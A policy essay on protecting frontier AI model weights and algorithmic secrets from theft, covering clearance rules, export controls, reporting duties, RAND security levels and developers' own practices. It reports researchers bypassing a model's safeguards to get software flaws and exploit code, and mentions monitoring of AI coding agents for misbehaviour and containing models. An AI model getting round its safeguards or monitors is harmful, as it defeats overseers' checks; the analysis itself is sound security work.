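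A company seeking classified work must also disclose foreign ownership, control or influence. DCSA asks about large foreign shareholders, foreign directors, debts to foreign lenders and income from abroad. If a foreign investor's stake is small, a board resolution barring the investor from classified work may be enough. A foreign company that owns the business outright may have to transfer its voting rights to American citizens with clearances, who then run the business largely without it. These rules would matter to AI developers because they need enormous amounts of capital, and some of it comes from funds owned by Gulf states.

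After that, DCSA inspects the company regularly and can require it to correct weaknesses. The company must report suspicious contacts, changes in ownership, lost secrets and troubling information about cleared employees. The employees must report certain foreign contacts and trips. DCSA bases its yearly count of foreign attempts on these reports, which also let it notice when the same consultant has written to several companies.

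An AI developer takes on the following duties only through a government contract or a subcontract:

- holding a facility clearance and vetting the staff who need one;
- limiting the influence of foreign owners on classified work;
- accepting DCSA's inspections and reporting suspicious contacts to it;
- reporting hacks that affect sensitive but unclassified defence information, normally within 72 hours;
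- meeting the department's cybersecurity standards for suppliers.

Criminal law, sanctions and export controls apply with or without a contract.

Even a contract may do little to protect the technology that spies want most. A developer can keep its classified work on a separate network with a few dozen cleared staff, or put it in a subsidiary and formally exclude the parent company, while several thousand people train the next model in the ordinary offices. The strict rules for the classified network don't make it any harder for someone in those offices to copy the training code.

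The fiscal 2026 defence act could narrow this gap. Section 1513 requires the Defense Department to write a framework for the physical and digital security of the AI it acquires. The department must add the framework to its contracting rules and its certification programme for suppliers' cybersecurity, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026), a law firm's note to clients. The rules will bind companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department. The department must also weigh the costs of security requirements against their benefits, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws.

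The word "develop" matters most because guarding only the military's copy of a model achieves little if the company also sells that model to the public. A thief can take the same weights from the company. A framework that covered the place where the developer trains and stores the model would protect both copies. But it would also bring military security rules into a commercial laboratory, and the developer might decide the contract wasn't worth it.

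Other parts of the act protect the department's own use of AI, but they don't protect AI companies from theft. Section 1512 requires a security policy for AI used within the department, covering dangers such as poisoned data and unauthorised access. Section 1532 bans AI from DeepSeek and from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, with exceptions for purposes such as research.

Contracts also give the department less leverage over AI developers than over arms makers. A company that builds fighter jets has few other customers, so it will accept almost any security rule. In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, a small sum for companies of their size. They could give up the contracts if the conditions threatened their commercial business.

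### The case for military-grade protection

Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, argues that leading AI laboratories have more in common with private nuclear facilities than with ordinary software companies. He doesn't think a company can defend itself against a determined foreign state, however strong its incentives. He also argues that a government that waits for a disaster will start much too late, because secure data centres and supply chains take years to build, while models improve within months.

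He would leave low-risk models alone and require safety evaluations and some secrecy for medium-risk ones. For the most dangerous models, he wants government-audited data centres, staff with security clearances and a classification system that treats the models and the methods used to build them as state secrets. The government would share the cost. He accepts that this falls short of a new Manhattan Project. He proposes these measures even though his other work is about the harm that excessive government secrecy does.

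His argument about timing is strong, and it supports starting slow work early, such as designing buildings and checking suppliers. His evidence that the danger is already this great is weaker. He relies heavily on the Gladstone report, which describes attacks that could disable a data centre for less than $20,000, and he writes that Chinese intelligence can probably already reach model weights. That may be so, but there is still no publicly documented case of a state stealing the weights of a leading model. The report shows that laboratories were vulnerable in 2025, not that anyone had taken their models.

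Military-grade security would also slow research. Clearances can take months, and rules that limit information to people who need it would stop researchers from trying out ideas on colleagues from other teams. At the pace of progress in the RAND study, a developer that lost eight months to security would need about twice as much computing power as a rival that hadn't. The delay could reduce the US lead that the security was supposed to protect. Applying the strictest rules only to the weights and a few valuable methods would do less damage, but someone would have to decide which methods those are while researchers are still inventing them.

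Secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. If a model's training methods were state secrets, outside scientists couldn't check a developer's safety claims, and an employee who warned the public could go to prison. Congress would have to do more of the checking, but it already does much of that work in private. The House committee passed its 2027 bill in a closed session, and Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026) reports that the committee usually writes and debates most of the bill that way.

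A larger role for the NSA also raises the old worry about domestic surveillance. AI companies hold records of conversations in which people discuss their health, marriages and politics. An agency that helps search a company's network for intruders might see those records, even if it didn't mean to. In 2024 the American Civil Liberties Union sued the NSA for documents about how the agency uses AI and how that affects civil liberties, FedScoop reported.

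Republicans share some of this concern. In the Senate Intelligence Committee's report, five Republican senators complain of intelligence agencies' "mission creep" into domestic affairs under President Biden. Section 609 of their bill would limit the legal meaning of intelligence to foreign intelligence and counterintelligence. That wouldn't restrain the NSA much here, because protecting an AI company from foreign spies is counterintelligence. The pilot in section 701 has a more direct limit, since it authorises no new collection on Americans. But the NSA would only have to consult the DNI's civil liberties officer, who couldn't stop it.

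A sensible rule would let the NSA give information to a developer and test any systems the developer volunteers, but bar it from live systems that hold customers' conversations. The developer's own staff could search those systems for the signs of intrusion the NSA had described. They might miss something the agency's experts would have caught, but no government agency would need to read customers' conversations.

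### Anthropic and the supply-chain designation

The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic shows what can happen when a protector is also a customer. Anthropic wanted assurances that the department wouldn't use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The department then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of defence work, and Anthropic went to court.

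The department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and courts have ruled differently on the two designations. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explained in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

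The wording of the laws may partly explain the difference. The law in the California case defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. The law in the appeals case refers to "any person", which fits an American company in a contract dispute more easily. But the California court's finding about retaliation is a problem for the department whatever definition it uses.

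The Defense Department would have conflicting interests if it both bought AI models and protected them from foreign services. As a buyer, it might resent a developer's ability to change or disable a model after delivery, because a commander can't rely on a system that might be altered or shut off in the middle of an operation. But if a foreign service had planted hidden behaviour in the model, the developer would need to change every copy quickly, including those already delivered, so a department responsible for security would want the developer to have this control. Both positions are reasonable, and an official responsible for both jobs would have to choose between them.

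A bigger difficulty is that the facts a developer has to share to get useful help could also support an argument that it is a supply-chain risk. These include which employees can alter the weights, how updates reach customers and where its defences are weak. There is no public sign that the Defense Department used information from security cooperation against Anthropic in this way. But after the appeals court's ruling, lawyers may advise a developer to tell the NSA and DCSA only what it must.

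Section 701 protects what companies share from public disclosure, but it doesn't stop the government from using it in a contract dispute. It also bans excluding companies for their political views, but a developer that lost its defence contracts after a quarrel would still lose its place in the pilot, and the warnings that come with it, unless it also supplied an intelligence agency. That wouldn't breach the ban, because the NSA wouldn't have excluded the company for its views. Similarly, under NSPM-11, a company in a dispute with the Defense Department may need an exception to keep receiving intelligence about threats.

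Moving the work to the FBI would reduce the conflict but not remove it. The FBI doesn't decide which AI the military buys, but it belongs to the Justice Department, whose lawyers defend the Defense Department in court. Part of the problem is that these agencies all belong to the same government, so a developer may not believe that what it tells one will stay there.

The NSA's knowledge of foreign hackers is too useful to give up because of this dispute, and the Defense Department needs strict rules for its own classified work. But a developer's access to warnings shouldn't depend on whether the department is happy with it as a supplier. Congress could drop section 701's requirement that participants supply the government, and could bar officials from using security information from the pilot in contract decisions. That ban would need an exception for real foreign threats, because the NSA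 would have to tell commanders using a model if it learned that a foreign agent controlled the developer's updates.

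## What should regulators be able to require?

The NSA's proposed pilot and the Defense Department's security rules would apply only to companies that supply the government. A regulator could require every large developer to protect its models, whether or not it wants government work. The main argument for this is that a theft can hurt people outside the company, and the company has no financial reason to count their losses when it decides how much security to buy.

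Suppose, hypothetically, that better protection costs a developer $200 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a serious theft from 10 per cent to 4 per cent. If a theft would cost the company $2 billion, the protection saves it an average of $120 million a year (six per cent of $2 billion). That is less than the protection costs, so a company that counts only its own losses won't buy it. But suppose the theft would also cost the country $8 billion, perhaps because a hostile state could use the model for hacking. The total loss is then $10 billion, and the protection saves an average of $600 million a year, three times what it costs.

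Economists call the $8 billion an externality, a cost that falls on outsiders. The government could order the company to buy the protection, or cover the $80 million a year the company would lose by buying it. It could also fine the company after a theft, but in this example the fine would have to exceed $1.3 billion to change the company's decision, and twice that if the government found out about only half of all thefts. A fine that large would give the company a strong reason to hide the theft.

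Developers already have a lot to lose from theft, which is a good reason to expect them to buy a lot of security, but not necessarily enough. In the example, the company would buy the protection without being required to if a theft would cost it more than about $3.3 billion, a small sum for a developer that hopes to be worth over a trillion. Suppose a theft would cost it $4 billion, so it buys the first $200 million of protection, and a second $200 million would cut the chance of theft from 4 per cent to 1 per cent. The company would not make the second purchase, because its expected loss would fall by only $120 million, even though the combined expected loss to the company and the country would fall by $360 million.

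Rules also become outdated quickly. If a rule covers models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, better methods will soon produce equally capable models below that threshold. At the pace of improvement in the RAND study, a developer could match a model two years later using an eighth of the computing power.

The objection about box-ticking is harder to answer. If most of the $200 million goes on paperwork and the chance of theft falls by one percentage point instead of six, the rule saves only $100 million, half of what it costs. Security staff who have to document controls also have less time to read access logs. A regulator can reduce the problem by testing results, for example by hiring a team to try to copy the weights without setting off an alarm, but somebody still has to decide how skilled the team should be.

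The case for requiring this protection also depends on numbers that nobody has. If the harm to the country were $1 billion rather than $8 billion, the protection would save only $180 million in total and wouldn't be worth requiring. The argument is therefore strongest for the few models whose theft would plainly be a national problem, and weak for other models.

### The export order of June 2026

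BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, can almost overnight stop a company from selling a product abroad. It used this power on two AI models in June 2026.

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They were the same model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

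On June 12, 2026, the US government sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use either of two Anthropic models. This included foreigners in the United States, even Anthropic's own employees, because American law treats releasing controlled technology to them as an export. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company had about 90 minutes to comply and no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

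BIS calls this kind of notice an "is informed" letter because it informs one company that one of its products needs a licence. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) notes that Nvidia received such letters in 2025 about exports to China. The letter to Anthropic relied on two powers: the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and an export regulation lets BIS require a licence when a product might reach a hostile country's military intelligence service. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere could deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

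Both powers were a stretch as a legal basis for the order. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, says that Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. BIS had also published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 saying that foreigners who use software remotely don't receive an export if no code or technology is transferred. A bill in Congress would give BIS authority over remote access, which would be unnecessary if BIS already had it. The regulation on military intelligence applies only to particular countries, but the order applied equally to Canadians and Russians.

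BIS's position has some merit. Export controls developed around goods that cross a border, but an AI developer can keep its weights in the United States and still let a foreign army use the model. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, describes what crosses the border as access to a capability, not possession of the technology. A law that ignored such access would miss most of what AI companies sell. But Congress should decide whether to extend the law to such access, and BIS extended it by private letter. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether his department had followed the interagency and public notice process in the 2018 Act (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)). S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told another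 House committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and didn't need one.

The shutdown also hurt the government. Some NSA analysts lost access to Mythos 5, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). They included the agency's red teams, which attack its own networks to find weaknesses before an enemy does. One source thought the NSA could still use earlier versions. The Bulwark complained that the government had taken away its own best tool just as the United States and its closest allies were warning of large AI-enabled cyberattacks. Outside the government, Cisco and the security firm Dragos kept an older version, Mythos Preview, while the European Union's cybersecurity agency lost its invitation to use the model, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic's Mythos Still Accessible to Early Users Despite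 US Shutdown Order*.

Commerce retreated in two steps. On June 26 it let a list of approved organisations and their foreign staff use Mythos 5 (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)), along with Anthropic's own foreign staff. On June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and blocks dangerous ones, and it stopped the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The company also promised to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. Frenkel and Swanson's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic’s most powerful AI models* reported that Commerce kept the right to reconsider if Anthropic broke its promises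 or circumstances changed.

People still disagree about how dangerous the bypass was. Anthropic said that several weaker models, including a competitor's, could find the same flaws, and Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) mentions an open letter in which more than 80 cybersecurity executives called the threat overstated. Anthropic wanted its product back, and Spencer Fane is a law firm that represented a customer suing the government, but Commerce doesn't appear to have published any evidence to the contrary. The customer dropped its case once the models returned, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) explains, so no court ruled on whether BIS had the authority it used.

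None of this made the models much harder to steal. Commerce was worried about people misusing them through Anthropic's service, and the remedy was a better filter on that service. The filter is separate from the model, so a thief who copied the weights wouldn't copy the filter with them. Anthropic's promise to address "security risks" could cover protecting the weights, but the public terms don't mention weights.

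The order did give BIS leverage it could use for that purpose. Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary review in Trump's June 2 executive order. OpenAI had already limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request, and BIS could press a developer to lock down its weights in the same way. But this would be a bad way to set security policy, because one developer's private promises don't bind the next, and a company that thinks BIS has misunderstood has no hearing or appeal. It might also discourage researchers from reporting flaws, since Amazon's researchers found a weakness in another company's model and within days that model was offline worldwide.

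### Controls on model weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced models abroad. The rule covered models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, but exempted any whose weights anyone could already download. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best downloadable ones, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. This second exemption was a clever way to keep the rule from becoming outdated, since the threshold would have risen automatically as open models improved.

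American companies, and those from certain allied countries, could have sent weights to most destinations without applying for a licence each time. In return, they would have had to meet strict BIS security conditions when storing the most advanced American weights abroad. These conditions came closer than anything in the June order to making developers guard their models. But an export rule applies only to what leaves the country. A developer could have met BIS's conditions at an overseas data centre while keeping an identical, less secure copy in California, which thieves would have targeted instead.

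The rule could still have helped prosecutors. Wilfully exporting a controlled item without a licence carries up to 20 years in prison, and prosecutors don't have to show that the thief meant to benefit a foreign government. The espionage case against Linwei Ding failed on that point. An engineer who sent controlled weights to a start-up in Shenzhen would have committed this crime whoever owned the start-up. But the rule wouldn't have covered the data-centre secrets that Ding took.

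The rule never had a real test. Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of it, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress. Two days before that, Commerce announced it would withdraw the rule, and Jeffrey Kessler told his enforcement staff to ignore it (Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*). Despite that title, BIS had still not formally repealed the rule more than a year later, and was planning to do so by the end of September 2026, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026). The law firm Pillsbury wrote that, in the meantime, companies had to judge the risk of not complying for themselves. So in June 2026 BIS was requiring licences for access to two models while declining to enforce its own rule on weights, which are much more useful to a foreign state than an account that Anthropic can close.

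### Standards from the Commerce Department

When members of Congress asked whether BIS had analysed Fable and Mythos itself, Jeffrey Kessler said that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of Commerce, was responsible for assessing models. The Center belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards for American industry. According to Anthropic, the Center's researchers tested Fable's safeguards from before and after the June order and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If they did, it is hard to see why Commerce thought the original safeguards were too weak to leave online.

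These tests measure little of the risk of theft, because a model could pass all of them even if hundreds of employees could copy its weights from a server. In July, Jeffrey Kessler called the restrictions a step towards objective standards across the government for reviewing frontier models (Swift, 2026, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*). Such standards would be welcome, but they would cover a model's release, and the most valuable time to steal a model may be before then.

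The Center could write a separate standard for guarding weights and algorithmic secrets. It could build on RAND's five levels of security and on a proposed standard from the Security Level 5 Task Force, which Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* describes as including monitoring and access controls. The Center can't make anyone follow a standard, but there is a precedent for another body doing so. NIST wrote the rules that defence suppliers follow for protecting sensitive unclassified information, and the Defense Department made them compulsory through contracts. Congress could similarly require the largest AI developers to meet the Center's standard and let the Center revise it every year or so. That would keep the details out of the statute, where they would be hardest to update.

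Someone other than the Center should probably handle enforcement, since developers would be more guarded with its testers if those testers could also recommend penalties. BIS has investigators and experience punishing companies, but it isn't an obvious choice either. It added no companies to its export blacklist between October 2025 and mid-July 2026, the longest gap since 2008, and it was asking Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million.

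### Foreign investors

The Treasury-led Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States reviews foreign investments and can recommend that the president block a takeover. In 2018 Congress let the committee also review smaller stakes in companies with critical technology if the investor gets a board seat, a right to attend board meetings, access to non-public technical information or a say in decisions about the technology.

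A Gulf state's investment fund might buy three per cent of a developer and gain the right to send an observer to board meetings. The observer could then legally learn which training method worked, what it cost and when the next model will be ready. The committee could approve the investment on condition that the observer leaves during technical discussions and that an independent monitor checks who has access to what. Conditional approval closes this route before anyone uses it, and is one of the few ways the federal government can impose security requirements on a purely commercial developer.

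The committee's weakness is that it acts only on deals. A developer that raises all its money from American investors never comes before the committee, however careless its security is. A foreign investor who takes no board seat and gets no access to technical information usually falls outside the committee's powers. Conditions on an investor with ties to a foreign government also do nothing about an employee who works for that government.

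Filing with the committee is often voluntary, but investors must notify it of certain deals that involve "critical technologies", which the law defines largely by reference to the export-control lists. If BIS removes model weights from its list, owning the weights of a frontier model will probably no longer be enough to make a company's technology critical. Repealing the Diffusion Rule could therefore mean that the committee hears about fewer investments in AI developers, though the officials who planned to withdraw the rule may have been thinking mainly about chip sales.

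### Reporting thefts

A reporting duty costs a company less than a security standard and would fill the gap in the public record. Federal law has no general reporting duty, and state laws come only a little closer to one.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including how they protect unreleased weights from theft by outsiders and their own staff. The state can fine a company for not following its framework. This makes some security compulsory, but each company writes its own framework and can lower the standard by promising less. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, whereas in the hypothetical example the fine had to exceed $1.3 billion to make the protection worth buying.

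The same law requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency office within 15 days. Stealing a model's weights counts as one only if it leads to death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and used it to read intercepted emails, the developer would not have to report the theft on that ground. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting safety incidents. Both laws fit espionage badly because they are mainly about disasters caused by AI. A state emergency office would also be an odd place to report a suspected spy, since the FBI would have to investigate.

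Developers that go public will have to publicly disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, unless the Attorney General finds that disclosure would endanger national security or public safety. This protects shareholders, but it also lets the thief learn that the company knows about the incident, so reports to the government for counterintelligence should be confidential.

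The Super Intelligence Force may recommend a federal duty, since its charter raises the question, according to Hindustan Times. Anthropic in a sense accepted such a duty in June, when it agreed to report malicious activity. But the government hasn't published the detailed terms, and "malicious activity" could mean customers who misuse the models, employees who steal them, or both.

When the duty to report starts would matter as much as the deadline. Google noticed on December 2, 2023 that Ding had uploaded files to a personal account. If companies had to report any suspicious copying of their most sensitive files within 72 hours, the FBI would have heard by December 5, before he booked his flight. If the duty began only once a company had confirmed a theft, Google might have waited until it found his earlier uploads around the end of the month. The FBI searched his home on January 6 anyway,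 so the slower rule would have helped it very little.

An early trigger for reporting would produce many false alarms, because engineers often copy files for innocent reasons. If every case went to the FBI, its agents would soon stop reading the reports carefully. Congress could limit the duty to cases where someone copies weights, or one of a short list of methods that each developer names in advance, and the company can't explain the copying after a day or two. It would also have to require developers to keep good access logs, since otherwise companies could have less to report simply because they monitored less closely.

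Reporting comes too late to prevent the first theft, but it can stop the same thief from completing a second, and it lets the government warn other developers while the method is still in use. Sanctions and most export penalties, which come after the technology has gone, do less to prevent further thefts. They may discourage a company that wants to do business in the United States, but they matter much less to a foreign intelligence service.

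### Can a regulator judge a company's defences?

A regulator that doesn't know what foreign spies are doing may require the wrong defences. It might, for example, make developers spend heavily on encrypting their servers while a foreign service was concentrating on recruiting data-centre technicians. The June order is discouraging because BIS relied on another part of its department to assess the models and did not put its letter through the review in which the State, Defense and Energy departments examine ordinary licence applications. If more people had been involved, someone might have asked whether other models could do the same thing, or noticed that the NSA was using Mythos.

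Still, an inspector can check a good deal without classified information, including how many people can copy the weights, whether the company deletes its logs after a week and whether a large download at night sets off an alarm. A colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google entrance while Ding was in China, and a routine comparison of badge and travel records might have caught that. Many of the weaknesses that a foreign intelligence service would exploit are also useful to a rival company or a disgruntled employee, so fixing them makes sense whoever the thief is.

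The nuclear industry has a workable way of handling the rest. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has no spies of its own, but it uses intelligence from other agencies to describe the attackers that a power plant must be able to defeat, including how they might be armed and whether someone inside might help them. It keeps the details secret. At least once every three years, it stages a mock attack on each plant to see whether the guards can stop it. The description gives inspectors a specific threat to test against, and plant managers can prepare for it without knowing which terrorist group it was based on.

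For AI, the NSA and the FBI could describe the thieves that a developer must withstand, and the Commerce Center could turn that description into a standard with public and classified parts. Testers with clearances would then try to steal a harmless file that the company guarded like its model weights. The investment committee already works a little like this, because the Director of National Intelligence must analyse the threat from each deal formally notified to the committee. A regulator would need some staff with clearances and a secure way to receive updates. The counterintelligence office that the Senate has proposed for Commerce might provide these.

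The comparison with nuclear plants doesn't hold for algorithmic secrets. Guards can't search a lorry for a short idea as they can for uranium, and no mock theft can show whether the thirty researchers who know it will keep quiet. A regulator could require a company to limit how many people know its most valuable methods, but it would have to trust the company to identify them, and a strict limit would slow the research. The case for a binding standard is much stronger for weights, because a company can keep them on a few servers and test their security repeatedly.

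## How much can AI developers do themselves?

Whatever a regulator required, the developers' own staff would have to do most of the security work, because they run the servers and decide who has access to them. A careful company can stop most thieves this way. But Anthropic says it can't yet stop the best foreign intelligence services, and some of what it would need to do so isn't for sale.

### RAND's five levels

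The usual scale for measuring a developer's security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND study. Its researchers interviewed about 30 specialists from government, the security industry and AI companies. They listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins, and asked which attackers could carry out each one. They then defined five security levels, each by the strongest attacker it would probably stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

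| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack everyone at once | Multifactor logins, basic staff training |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Few people with access, a programme to detect insiders, two independent layers of defence |
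| 4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence services | Key protections built into hardware, vetting of investors, four layers |
| 5 | The few operations that the most capable states put first | Weights on a completely isolated network, supervision of everyone who enters, eight layers |

The same intelligence service could carry out a level 4 or a level 5 attack, depending on how badly it wants the weights. RAND estimates that leading services can run more than 100 level 4 operations a year, but a top-priority target gets a dedicated team and tools built for the job.

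At level 5, security takes priority over keeping the system running. If an urgent fault appeared on the isolated network, engineers couldn't plug in an outside device to diagnose it. The company would have to make its own hardware and software or buy them from an extremely reliable source. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet reach this level, and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security agencies.

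The specialists mostly agreed about levels 1 and 2, but much less about the highest levels. Some thought the level 3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a major state. Levels 4 and 5 are therefore informed guesses about what would work.

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, is trying to turn the top security level into something engineers can build. About 100 people are working on the technical side, including security engineers from the leading developers. The group's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) adapts the federal government's catalogue of security controls to AI data centres and sets out 43 controls, with the aim of reaching level 5 by 2028 or 2029. The first version concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff, because a company can't build a shielded data centre at short notice.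 According to MATS, a research training programme, the team is also prototyping mock data centres with developers. The standard is voluntary, so even developers that help to write it don't have to follow it.

### Where the developers stand

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay by an outsider, puts the leading developers at roughly level 3. Other evidence points both higher and lower. Anthropic lets only approved software run on its employees' computers, which is a level 4 measure. But in *Security*, a May 2025 talk, a leader of the SL5 Task Force said that researchers sometimes still kept model weights on their laptops, which even level 2 prohibits. She expected the practice to decline.

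Anthropic's account also suggests that a level 3 rating is generous. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic says that its protections aim to stop most criminals and corporate spies, but not "sophisticated insiders" or state programmes that target the company. This group of insiders covers any insider who has lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. RAND's level 3 should stop insiders, so Anthropic's stated aim fell short of it on this point, although several of its controls would make theft by insiders harder.

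Some known lapses were much more ordinary. In April 2026, according to the essay, an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview, an early version of Anthropic's restricted model, on the day its limited release began. A badly configured website system had already revealed the model's existence, and Anthropic had also exposed the source code of its programming tool by mistake. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system. None of these accounts describes a theft of weights, but a foreign service would rather use a careless contractor than an expensive secret hacking tool. RAND also points out that strong defences against one kind of attack don't make up for weak defences against another.

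Anthropic may look worse than its rivals partly because it publishes more. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi (2026) wrote that he had expected mistakes at least as bad as those described in the company's August report, but hadn't expected Anthropic to disclose them all.

### What the companies say they do

At Anthropic, a second employee has to approve requests for access to model weights. The company also limits how fast data can leave its most sensitive systems. The weights of a large model take up terabytes, so this limit gives the security team time to notice a theft. It does little to protect algorithmic secrets, which may fit in a short message.

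Anthropic wants to have central records of all its critical development work by January 2027, with AI searching them for suspicious behaviour by employees or by its own models, a plan it calls "eyes on everything". Searching the records will be the hard part. In February an AI system that checked the work of Anthropic's coding assistants for signs of misbehaviour raised around 10,000 alerts a week. Other AI models sorted these, and a researcher read summaries and about 20 full transcripts. Monitoring for spies would also raise many false alarms, because engineers copy files all day for good reasons. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security specialist's summary, some of the company's monitoring still didn't cover every employee.

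Anthropic also runs a few more ambitious security projects. The candidates in its *Previous goals* included continuous vetting of staff in high-risk roles and an attempt to identify its most valuable algorithmic secrets. The company instead chose to prototype a highly secure research environment and develop a way to check that a model's answers come from the correct weights, which would help expose a saboteur who had secretly altered or replaced the model. Both projects are useful, but neither deals directly with employees recruited as spies or leaked methods, the dangers that most worried the specialists in RAND's later study. Anthropic may be working on those without disclosing it, since it withholds parts of its plans to avoid helping attackers.

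OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* ties the company's security to what a model can do. A model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability needs safeguards before release. One that reaches "Critical" needs them during development too, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. A group of company leaders recommends the safeguards, senior management can reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

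OpenAI also trains its staff in habits that cost almost nothing. According to Mint, it tells them not to wear its logo outside the office, to use privacy screens on public transport and to wipe whiteboards after meetings in case someone has recruited a cleaner to spy. These habits are well suited to protecting algorithmic secrets, which a stranger could photograph on a whiteboard. They wouldn't have stopped the engineer accused of hiding a recorder in an OpenAI meeting room, who was allowed to be in the building.

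*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares 12 companies' policies and lists protecting weights among their shared elements. Google DeepMind's policy uses RAND's scale as a guide and recommends a higher security level for models that could speed up AI research than for those that could help with cyberattacks. These recommendations don't show what level Google has reached, though, and the company took a year and a half to notice Linwei Ding's copying.

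Companies set all these policies themselves and can change them. Anthropic's original policy committed it to introducing stricter safeguards, including against theft, if a model passed a certain level of capability. Early versions listed specific controls, which Anthropic later dropped as too rigid. Anthropic now describes its security goals as "not hard commitments" and publishes separate recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. This is honest and makes sense for a company whose rivals might not follow, but it means outsiders can't rely on the strongest measures until every large developer has to adopt them.

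### Does heavy security ruin research?

There was little evidence of how much developers could do themselves until 2026, when OpenAI tightened security on the systems where it trains and tests its models. It acted after an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and after early signs that Astra, a model then in development, might have reached the Critical level in hacking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays" to the company's frontier research. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, and in mid-August a significant number of Astra's workloads were still waiting to move to safer systems. The new monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the model activity it covers.

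That is expensive, but it wouldn't ruin a developer. At the pace of progress in RAND's later study, a company that added 20 per cent to all its computing costs would fall about two months behind a rival that added nothing, and OpenAI monitors only part of its computing. The delays may have hurt more. Some came from rebuilding systems in a hurry, which a company could partly avoid by planning ahead. OpenAI was also mainly trying to contain its own models, so its experience is only a rough guide to the expense and delay of keeping thieves out, though isolating a network serves both purposes.

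Anthropic tested this more directly by rebuilding its main ways of working in a prototype with extreme security, to see how much they would slow down. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks would be practical within one or two years. By October it planned to run some trained models in isolated environments "in the near future". It hasn't given a figure for the lost productivity, and because the test mostly left out physical security, any figure would understate the loss from the full set of security measures.

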